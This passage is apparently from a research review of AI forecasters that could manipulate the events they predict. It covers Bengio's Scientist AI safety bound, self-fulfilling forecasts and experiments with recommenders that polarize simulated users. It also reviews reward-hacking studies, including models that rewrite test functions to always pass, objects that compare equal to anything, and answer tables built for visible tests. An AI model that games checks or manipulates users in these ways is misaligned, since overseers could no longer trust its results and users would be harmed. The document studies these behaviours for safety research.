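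They prove that the posterior has this symmetry, but they don't prove that any practical training process has it. They call the requirement strong and hard to verify from a model's behaviour. The symmetry also holds only between futures with equal prior probability, so its implications for a preference for predictable outcomes are less clear. The main protection against that preference is the simpler rule that training never rewards predictions for their effects.

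### The bound

Even with an honest target, training passes through imperfect predictors, and some of these might be dangerous. The designers first name a harmful event H, such as humans losing the ability to shut the system down. Before publishing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much publication would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), compared with giving no answer. This guardrail withholds the answer if the estimated increase reaches a threshold. A predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail, its answers together raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, measured under the honest posterior.

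The theorem states that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors concern loss bands, which are groups of predictors with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among random, untrained networks. In a low-loss band, these are the random networks that happen to predict as well as a trained one. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share in any band.

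The numbers in this table are invented.

| Loss band | Dangerous share among random networks | Highest dangerous share during training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 2 times |
| Middle | 5 in a billion | 500 in a billion | 100 times |
| Low | 2 in a billion | 40 in a billion | 20 times |

Here R_shell is 5 in a billion and C_bad is 100, so the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 2 million. If training instead made the dangerous share in the low band 100 million times larger, the bound would be 50%.

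The short proof splits the probability by band, replaces each band's share with the largest one allowed, and adds up the results. The theorem assumes that C_bad exists and doesn't show that either factor is small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the factors directly in practice, and they suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Such a search could show that R_shell is not small if it found many of them, but it could not prove that R_shell is small.

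An appendix gives a simpler result that doesn't need C_bad. If the predictor approaches the posterior, the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. But even an honest posterior could do harm through many answers that each pass the guardrail. For example, if 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.04 and the effects add up, the chance of disaster rises from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore list the safety of the guarded posterior as a separate assumption.

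### Does rarity survive training?

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors should be rare, using the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band made any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10^−20000 would make all 10,000. Bengio makes a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play has a 10^−200 chance of finding a winning strategy.

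Yet Go programs do learn winning strategies, because their training rewards winning. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such calculations to the creationist argument that evolution couldn't have found working proteins because they are too small a fraction of possible ones. The rarity of something among random candidates is weak evidence about whether a selection process will find it. Pessimists about AI have also used counting arguments to conclude that training will produce scheming systems, and *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* argues that these provide almost no evidence.

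Bengio and colleagues add C_bad to the counting argument because training is not a random draw. They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal favoring dangerous predictors, so any concentration on them would be accidental. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with Go, where the signal is explicit.

The argument is less convincing about accidental concentration. The figure of 10^−20000 requires errors to be independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. A trained network uses the same internal machinery to answer many questions, and training favours machinery that works across all of them. One flaw in how the network estimates harm could therefore cause all 10,000 errors. If one random low-loss network in a million had such a flaw, R_shell would be at least one in a million. A learned search for high-scoring answers, which a bias towards simplicity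 might favour, could also produce many coordinated errors.

The second appendix breaks the dangerous share in a band into more detailed terms:

share ≤ exp(K + M + ln N − dΨ).

K measures how well the features that guide training, such as gradients, happen to single out dangerous predictors, and M measures any bias toward them in the starting networks. N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. The dimension d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, and Ψ is how much each dimension contributes to rarity. In an invented example where d is a million, Ψ is 0.001 and the other three terms add up to 200, the limit is e^−800, or about 10^−347. If Ψ were 0.0001, the exponent would be +100 and the formula would provide no guarantee.

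Bengio and colleagues warn that this rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions where networks with the same loss vary widely. Shared machinery is one plausible reason harmful errors might lie in those directions. The formula gives the conditions under which manipulative predictors would be rare, but K and Ψ would have to be measured to estimate how likely those conditions are to hold.

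They also consider a hidden optimizer, a part of the network that learned to pursue its own goal. They argue that it would either show up in the system's explanations of its answers or have to consistently make errors that the objective penalizes. This argument is more persuasive for a long deception than for a slight bias in a few forecasts.

The argument also covers only networks trained from a random starting point. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialized network could do only by extraordinary luck, but that developers lose it if they fine-tune an existing language model. Such a model has already learned from text written by people with goals. Bengio expects early versions to fall short of the theorem's conditions, and plans to test both fine-tuned models and small ones trained from scratch.

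### A single forecast

The rarity argument covers harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, but a single self-fulfilling forecast may need much less. Suppose H is the bank's failure, and the chance of a run is 20% if the newspaper prints nothing. For an honest predictor, 10%, 60% and 90% would all be consistent forecasts, and the guardrail would block 90% because it raises the log-odds of a run by about 3.6.

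For the newspaper to print 90%, the predictor would have to make two systematic overestimates. It would have to overstate the chance of a run after every printed figure from 10% to 60%, and predict that the bank would probably fail if the newspaper printed nothing. The scaffold would then identify 90% as the only consistent forecast and rate it as nearly harmless. If each overestimate occurred independently in 1% of predictors, one predictor in 10,000 would make both, a far larger share than 10^−20000.

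Many manipulative forecasts would not raise the chance of any harm on the designers' list, so the bound doesn't cover them. For example, a predictor could make thousands of ordinary events slightly more predictable by influencing which firms find investors or which researchers find partners. The reason to doubt that a predictor would do this is that training never rewarded it, which is the same reason to expect honesty from any forecaster trained only on resolved questions.

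### Later training runs

The fixed dataset protects only one training run at a time, because developers may train a successor on data that includes events the previous predictor influenced. If 10% of banks failed after the newspaper printed a 10% forecast, the Scientist AI is supposed to attribute that rate partly to the forecast, and so distinguish it from the 20% risk when no forecast appears. But it would not learn what happens after a 50% forecast if nobody had published one.

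*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum critique of the 2025 proposal, objects more broadly that passive data, however plentiful, can't identify causes without causal assumptions or actions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for instance that causes usually come before their effects. Bengio answered in the interview with 80,000 Hours that the predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what followed. Such records may not show how people react to a forecaster they trust far more than any earlier one.

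In response to the worry about later data, Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor gains nothing in its current run by manipulating what its successor will learn from. That removes a direct incentive, but selection for influence could return between runs if a company compared several Scientist AI designs by the accuracy of their published forecasts and developed only the best one further. This could defeat the rule's purpose even if every training run obeyed it. Bengio and colleagues also prove the theorem only for a single predictor, and they leave interactions among several to future work.

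### Who chooses the fixed point

Because the predictor only answers what-if questions, the scaffold has to choose when several forecasts would each be accurate if published. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit. They permit choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which is 10% in the bank example. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the least committal forecast. If that means the one closest to 50%, the newspaper would print 60%, and a run on the bank would be more likely than not.

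The criterion also matters when no forecast is consistent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could then publish the forecast that comes closest. In Hudson's intensive care unit, where only forecasts above 70% trigger extra care, that forecast is exactly 70%, since every other one is further from the true risk. This simple accuracy rule picks the same forecast as a score maximizer, and no patient gets the extra care. If the unit also gives no extra care when it has no forecast, the guardrail would detect no added harm. A scaffold that minimized predicted deaths would publish an inaccurate figure above 70%, which would save lives.

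*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes having the oracle report a set of probabilities, so that it does not choose among self-fulfilling answers. The worry is that any freedom to choose among them gives a capable system a way to steer events. Heitzig accepts that answers will still influence people, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn.

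Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle reports the set C, and let f(∅) be the probability when it gives no answer. Readers may narrow a reported set to any part of it and act on that part. Heitzig therefore asks for a set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Several sets may satisfy this equation, and the oracle reports the smallest. A smallest set always exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, because enlarging C can only add possible results. To find it, the oracle starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds the probabilities that would result from reporting each subset of the current set. If this takes infinitely many steps, the oracle may also need to add the limits these probabilities approach.

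In the intensive care example, if patients get no extra care without a forecast, the first result is 90%. Reporting 90% triggers the extra care and lowers the result to 20%, so the oracle adds 20%. Reporting 20% leads to 90% again, and reporting both must lead to one or the other, so the process stops. The answer is the pair 20% and 90%, which gives doctors much more information than a forecast of 70%.

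For probabilities of single events, Heitzig also considers reporting an interval. It runs from the probability if no forecast were published to the fixed point that repeated consultation would reach, provided that readers' reactions rise smoothly with the forecast and that a range never provokes a reaction outside those its individual figures would provoke. For the bank, repeated consultation gives 20%, 15.8%, 12.9%, 11.3% and so on toward 10%, so the newspaper would print "10% to 20%".

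Removing the oracle's choice doesn't make the result safe. If depositors were already nervous and the chance of a run without a forecast was 65%, the same procedure would give "65% to 90%". Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which would give "10% to 90%" in both cases. Someone still has to decide which version to use. The method also needs an estimate of how people would react to every possible set. Heitzig leaves open how to make those estimates when outcomes can be observed only for the report the oracle publishes.

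## Small experiments in which learners could influence their data

Researchers can test directly whether a learner exploits its influence over its data by building a small artificial world that reacts to its outputs. The experiments closest to the question predate today's language-model forecasters. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a learner would give up some of its current score to make its later data easier. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues described an early version of the idea in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

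The bank forecast changes the event it predicts, but these learners could gain only in later rounds. A similar case would be a forecaster that announces a bank will fail so that it won't face later questions about that bank.

### Two tests with a built-in temptation

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Honest predictions then have an expected total squared error of 2 per round. A learner fails the test if it instead always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number, which reduces the expected error to about 1.25.

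The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues wanted learners that optimized only for the current round's reward, so cooperating counts as failure in this test.

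Ordinary gradient training almost never failed either test. In the second test, the policy was a single number, the probability of defecting, and a policy-gradient method adjusted it using only the current reward. Policy gradients do reinforce influence on the current reward, but here the benefit of cooperating came one round later, so the update left it out.

### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often failed both tests. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

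An outer loop can favour influence because it compares learners after the delayed benefits have arrived, but the learners cooperated even when the outer loop copied them after every round and used only that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five cooperating learners, one of which switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. In the next round the copy also earns 0.5, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5. By the third round both defectors earn −0.5 and the cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop starts to replace defectors with cooperators. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so its current reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

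They checked each explanation separately. First they replaced the outer loop with a policy-gradient method that maximized the total reward over each interval. This method produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round, so a longer horizon is enough by itself to produce cooperation.

Then they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which chooses actions by the average reward that followed each one, again with no weight on later rewards. If the previous move were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. The two averages can end up almost equal, and the learner keeps cooperating.

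This happened in 10 of 30 runs. In the failing runs that Krueger and colleagues plotted, the learner cooperated 80–90% of the time. The behavior persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, it occurred only when the learner started with a made-up memory of defection going badly and with its previous move set to "cooperate". Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect.

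A later review on the Alignment Forum added no new results but agreed that a system whose safety depends on short-sightedness needs a very careful argument that it is short-sighted. The review compared the Q-learner to someone who chooses actions based on what has tended to accompany them, whether or not the actions caused it.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy, context swapping, in which each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the next learner to arrive benefits from its cooperation. Because population-based training compares learners with one another, helping a rival lowers a learner's chance of being copied. Swapping brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, and no Q-learner cooperated more than half the time. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every round, where learners still cooperated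 up to 20% of the time.

### A simulated news site

The third experiment is more realistic. A small neural network predicts which of ten kinds of article a visitor will click, and the site uses these predictions to choose the top article. When a visitor sees an article, visitors of that type become more interested in similar ones. Visitors who like what they see also return more often, so clicks can become easier to predict if the site loses the visitors whose clicks are hard to guess.

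Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using 20 learners in each. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but visitors' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of visitors changed faster too, typically leaving the site with only one type of visitor after a few hundred steps. Some change was inevitable because every recommendation in the simulation affects the visitors, but population-based training increased it even though both sets of trials used the same measure of success.

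One result looks like an effect of capability. Learners with the outer loop changed their visitors less than learners without it when accuracy was below 60%, but above 60% they changed them more, even compared with learners of equal accuracy. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive.

This is at most weak evidence about the effect of scale, because all the networks had the same design and none was larger or more general than the others. Accuracy is also a poor measure of skill here, since it rises when visitors become more predictable. An experiment could separate skill from the visitors' predictability by testing every learner on the same unchanged group of visitors.

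Context swapping did not help on the news site. It slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and it had no significant effect on the visitors when there was one. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable once the copies of the site have diverged, because the best recommendations then differ between copies. It would probably also be unsuitable for forecasters with different audiences.

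### Recommenders that plan ahead

Later simulations used recommender systems explicitly trained to maximize future as well as immediate reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a Q-learner to make 30 recommendations in a row to one of five simulated users. It could choose left-wing, centrist or right-wing articles, and its reward was clicks. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own.

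A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. Showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore reduced expected clicks by 0.3 at first. But it also raised the chance of later clicks on left-wing articles, up to a maximum of 75%, which could more than make up for the loss over the remaining rounds.

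The Q-learner learned this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics, then mostly showed articles from the opposing side, and in the second half mostly showed articles the user agreed with. It did the same with partisan users who were not in its training. It could not polarize the centrist user, and followed that user's existing preferences instead.

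A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the most successful source earned rewards similar to those of the polarizing policy. Repeated training runs still consistently arrived at the polarizing policy, so a learner may adopt manipulation for a fairly small advantage. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy, because the neural-network version might have settled on a good, harmless policy even when manipulation scored higher. Their experiment therefore shows where an ideal learner ends up, but not how capable a neural network must be to get there.

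*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that planned ahead to maximize long-run engagement. The simulated users chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving users toward those preferences.

Carroll and colleagues also judged the chosen content by the preferences users had at the start and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the recommender had shown them content at random. The table gives average total scores, where higher is better.

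| Recommender | Engagement | By original preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-horizon, trained on a model of the users | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |

The long-horizon recommender gained more engagement but shifted users' preferences so that they liked content they would otherwise have disliked. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. Penalizing the long-horizon recommender for these shifts largely prevented them, though engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28.

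In the experiment in the last row, Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on 7,500 records of past interactions, then trained a recommender on that model. The recommender learned to shift the preferences of the users they later tested it on, without interacting with those users during training. Old data protect against manipulation only if training scores each answer against the recorded outcome. If developers instead use the data to simulate an audience and reward a forecaster for what happens in the simulation, the forecaster's influence on that audience affects its score.

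These results don't show how common such behaviour would be elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting is like this.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies similar incentives in language models. It trains them on feedback from simulated users, some of whom reward responses that are bad for the user. Even if only a very small fraction of users do this, the models can learn to target them with manipulation. These models are far more general than the earlier recommenders, but they are rewarded for approval, not forecast accuracy.

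### Retraining against direct optimization

Simulations of performative prediction compare learning rules more directly. In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) tested performative gradient descent against ordinary gradient steps and repeated retraining. Performative gradient descent compares the data from several recent deployments to estimate how changing the model changes the data, then adds that effect to the ordinary gradient to estimate the full gradient.

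In one simulation, a seller sets prices for five goods, and demand for each falls as its price rises. Ordinary gradient steps treat demand as fixed, so they keep raising prices past the level that brings in the most revenue. Performative gradient descent also raises prices at first, because it needs a few deployments to estimate how they affect demand. It then lowers them toward the revenue-maximizing level.

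In a simulation where spammers rewrite their emails to get past the current filter, training with the full gradient led to a loss about 9% lower than training with ordinary gradient steps. Repeated retraining did worse than both, alternating between two poor filters.

The largest difference came from a linear regression in which the deployed model changed the relationship it was meant to predict. Ordinary gradient steps and retraining both reached the stable point, while performative gradient descent reached the optimum, where the loss was more than ten times lower. This fits the theory well, but the gap depends on a penalty on large coefficients that Izzo and colleagues added to the loss. The random noise in the outcomes was the same whichever model they deployed, so without the penalty the squared error would have been lowest at a stable point. The experiment shows that the training methods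 can reach very different solutions, but it doesn't show a forecaster gaining by making outcomes more predictable.

Repeated retraining doesn't become direct optimization when it runs for more rounds. In a credit-scoring simulation, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) compares retraining methods that use different amounts of past data. Averaged over 500 runs of up to 50 rounds each, all the methods ended at roughly the same stable point. Using more past data made the path to that point smoother but sometimes raised the loss along the way. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) also uses repeated retraining to look for a stable classifier, rather than the one with the lowest loss after accounting for its own influence on the data.

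Researchers in this field usually consider a model successful if it does well on the data it produces. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's purpose as finding algorithms that produce such models. This is reasonable for a seller setting prices, but a newspaper forecasting a bank run could succeed in the same way by announcing that the bank will certainly fail. In the experiments by Izzo and colleagues, the learner took its influence into account because the researchers had programmed it to, so the experiments are not evidence that a learner would start doing so on its own.

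### How little the learners' capability varied

These experiments changed the training procedure much more than the capability of the learner.

| Experiment | Learner | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues, two tests | One or two adjustable numbers, or a pair of estimated rewards | Learning rule, outer loop, population size, copying interval, context swapping |
| Krueger and colleagues, news site | Network with one layer of 100 hidden units | Outer loop, context swapping, speed at which visitors changed |
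| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Table of estimated rewards | Type of user |
| Carroll and colleagues | Policy choosing among six mixes of content | Planning horizon, penalty, real or modelled users in training |
| Izzo and colleagues | Small models, such as a regression with one coefficient | Learning rule, type of problem |

None of these experiments compared small learners with large ones. The closest any came to increasing compute was in the prisoner's dilemma tests by Krueger and colleagues, where the population ranged from 10 learners to 1,000. Training 1,000 learners takes about 100 times as much computation as training 10, and the larger populations failed more often. But the extra computation went into selection by score. It made unusual learners more likely to appear and be copied, while each learner remained as simple as before.

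Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a learner would ignore it even with unlimited capacity and training. By that definition, a larger learner should pass the tests as long as the training procedure hides the incentive. Their results for ordinary gradient training are consistent with this, but the experiments were unlikely to contradict it, because a policy consisting of one number can't represent its environment or work out that cooperating would bring more reward later. The argument that a general reasoner could discover manipulation for itself is about systems that can do both.

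The next step is to give forecasters of different sizes the same training in an environment that reacts to their forecasts. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with language models. Hudson's experiment with small networks and a simulated decision maker comes closest, but it varied the scoring rule rather than network size.

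## Does exploiting a flawed objective grow with capability?

Several studies compare small and large models on reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways the designers did not intend, and their results conflict on whether it grows with capability. A forecaster that caused a bank run to improve its accuracy would be reward hacking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a similar hypothetical, in which a system rewarded for trading profits illegally manipulates the stock market. If reward hacking generally grew with capability, that would be indirect evidence that more capable forecasters converge on manipulation.

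### Early evidence of sudden shifts

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained reinforcement learning agents in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic control, Covid-19 policy and blood glucose control. They rewarded the agents with a flawed score and separately measured the result they wanted. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, how finely the agent could choose its actions, and how much noise its observations contained. More capable agents often earned a higher score but produced a worse result.

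In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Larger networks learned to hold cars back on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the drivers there stuck.

Pan and colleagues called some of these changes phase transitions. At a certain level of capability, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively and the true result dropped sharply. Developers testing slightly weaker agents would have had little warning. However, each agent was specialized for a single simulation.

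### Larger language models that cheat more

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar trend in language models. They trained models on competitive programming problems and rewarded them for the share of tests that their programs passed. The training tests were incomplete and had three loopholes. For example, a program could pass every check of its answer by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, which had no influence on training, measured whether the programs worked. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the training tests and below 10% on the complete set.

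After training, 8% of the programs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters were hacks, compared with 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. During training, the 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families all ended with hack rates between 45% and 50%, so the behaviour isn't limited to one family.

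Beigi and colleagues also showed the models finished programs and asked whether each was correct, whether a weak set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered best of the 7–8 billion parameter models in the comparison, but it hacked less often than the other instruction-tuned models (those given extra training to follow instructions). A model can therefore be better at recognizing exploits without using them more often.

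### Larger models that hack less

Other studies find the opposite trend. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features and revise their code until it passed. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. The paper measured reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one.

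This measure is a weaker guide to exploitation than its name suggests. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was roughly the share of hidden tests that a model failed. It would shrink as models became better programmers, even if their tendency to exploit loopholes never changed. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had written each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

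One of the rare exploits involved an agent that had to write a C compiler. It first wrote a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it produced a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search program selected the table because it had the higher visible score. In general, longer searches did not reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings they widened it.

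In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to answer questions about images and to refuse unsafe requests. One reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals, so a model could get it by refusing harmless questions. A better reward also depended on how the response compared with a reference answer. A much larger AI model then judged which responses were hacks.

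| Parameters | Hacks under the reward favouring refusals | Hacks under the reward using reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked both rewards less, but scale didn't make either reward safe to train on. At 32 billion parameters, the AI judge still rated 54.9% of responses under the first reward and 26.4% under the second as worse than the model's responses before reinforcement learning. All the models came from one family. The judge could also miss subtler hacks by larger models, which would exaggerate the decline in hacking.

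### Comparing the returns

A more capable model is more likely to succeed at an exploit, but it is also more likely to earn the score honestly. Whether hacking grows with capability depends on which approach yields the higher expected score.

Suppose a model exploits a loophole in a share x of its attempts. Exploits earn an average reward of E and honest attempts earn H. An average policy-gradient update then changes the model's tendency to exploit (the log-odds of x) in proportion to

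x(1 − x)(E − H).

Hacking spreads if E is larger than H and dies out if E is smaller. The factor x(1 − x) is tiny when exploits are rare, so hacking grows slowly at first even if E is much larger than H.

The next table uses invented success rates and assumes that a successful hack and a correct solution earn the same reward.

| Task | Small model | Large model | What training favours as models grow |
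|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, difficult exploit | 5% honest, 2% exploit | 20% honest, 60% exploit | Honesty, then hacking |
| Easy problem, difficult exploit | 40% honest, 2% exploit | 95% honest, 60% exploit | Honesty throughout |
| Moderate problem, easy exploit | 30% honest, 50% exploit | 80% honest, 50% exploit | Hacking, then honesty |

The experiment by Beigi and colleagues resembles the case where both the problem and the exploit are hard, because contest problems are difficult and using the loopholes required some understanding of how the tests worked. The image questions with reference answers are closer to the case where the exploit is easy, since refusing takes no skill and larger models are better at answering.

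This comparison of returns doesn't explain all of the results. The reward that favoured refusals did not depend on whether answers were correct, so larger models had no obvious way to earn more of it honestly, yet their hacking fell by more than half. They may have started with better answers and changed less during training. Yao and colleagues also tried a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, which left no honest way to score well. From 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed near one-half with one training algorithm and near two-thirds with another. With a third algorithm it fell from 67.2% to 45.5%, which the comparison would not predict.

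Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. In their account, training reduces complicated human goals to a simple score, and strong optimization then finds easier ways to raise the score than doing the task. They cite research in which continued training against a learned reward kept raising the score while the true quality of the answers began to fall. This is good evidence that hacking gets worse with more optimization of a fixed, flawed score, but weaker evidence that it gets worse with larger models, because doing the task may become the easier option for them.

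### When honest reward is scarce

Wu and Tang (2026) test this explanation most directly in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems, and let the models overwrite the function that ran the tests. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests, even if the model had replaced them.

Both models went through three phases, and the pattern recurred in five runs of each model with different random seeds. For about the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked the answers, and the models' programs failed those tests. For roughly the next fifteen steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time with functions that printed a message and always passed. After training, the 4-billion-parameter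 model hacked on 99.9% of new problems and the 3-billion-parameter model on 78.9%.

Wu and Tang then changed how much reward the models could earn without hacking. Given easy and medium problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never returned to hacking. The 3-billion-parameter model, which solved fewer, still returned to it. In another experiment, they limited how many correct solutions out of 256 attempts could count toward each update, testing limits from 50 down to 10. Lower limits made hacking take over sooner.

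The limits are especially informative because they didn't change the loophole or the models' initial abilities. But scarcity seems to better explain when hacking took over than how common it became. On the hard problems, the 3-billion-parameter model was the weaker programmer but ended up hacking less.

Two other studies also link hacking to difficulty with the intended task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five leading models in text-based games and found that most hacked more as the tasks became harder. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models began cheating when their true reward stopped rising, and two others when it fell, although the cheating may have caused the fall. However, *Countdown-Code* also reports less hacking on a harder set of programming problems, which it attributes to hacks being harder to carry out there.

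Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. They recorded 325 training runs with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach this point sooner.

Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks the chances of a correct answer, a hack and any other result for each programming problem, without representing the neural network. It samples some attempts, updates these chances using effects learned from real training runs, and repeats. They fitted it to ten runs of the small model, then predicted when hacking would typically begin in the larger model under eight training set-ups. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five real runs of each set-up.

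These predictions required only the larger model's initial behaviour, not any of its training runs. This suggests that when hacking starts depends more on how often each behaviour occurs and how much reward it earns than on model size itself. The simulator still needs earlier runs with the same problems and loophole, so it can't predict hacking in an unfamiliar environment.

Hacking also began earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves most of the hard problems for late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with the hacks. More attempts per problem also made hacking take over sooner. If one attempt in 1,000 is a hack, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one about 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6.2% of the time.

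### Thresholds, real and apparent

A behaviour has a capability threshold if it goes from almost absent to common over a narrow range of capability. Beigi and colleagues describe their results for different model sizes as threshold-like, but they report final hack rates for only three sizes. The hack rate rose by 18 percentage points per doubling of model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (about 2.2 doublings), and by 17 points from 7 to 14 billion (one doubling). A steady rise with the logarithm of model size fits these numbers just as well as a threshold.

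The comparison may not isolate the effect of size either. The results for 7 billion parameters match those of a base model, but those for 14 billion closely match an instruction-tuned model's, so part of the last increase may come from the tuning.

Even with many model sizes, an all-or-nothing measure can make a smooth improvement look sudden, for example when an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any one goes wrong.

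| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that the exploit works |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A researcher who recorded only successful exploits would see almost none until the model got about 80% of the steps right. Measuring each step separately would show the model improving much earlier.

Beigi and colleagues did something like this when they questioned their 14-billion-parameter model during training. Their measure of whether it could judge a program's correctness reached 25% at step 27, the one for predicting what weak tests would accept at step 47, and the one for explaining the exploit at step 103. The model's hack rate didn't reach 25% until about step 164. When the model hacked in fewer than 5% of its attempts but often showed all three abilities, its hack rate 20 steps later averaged 37%.

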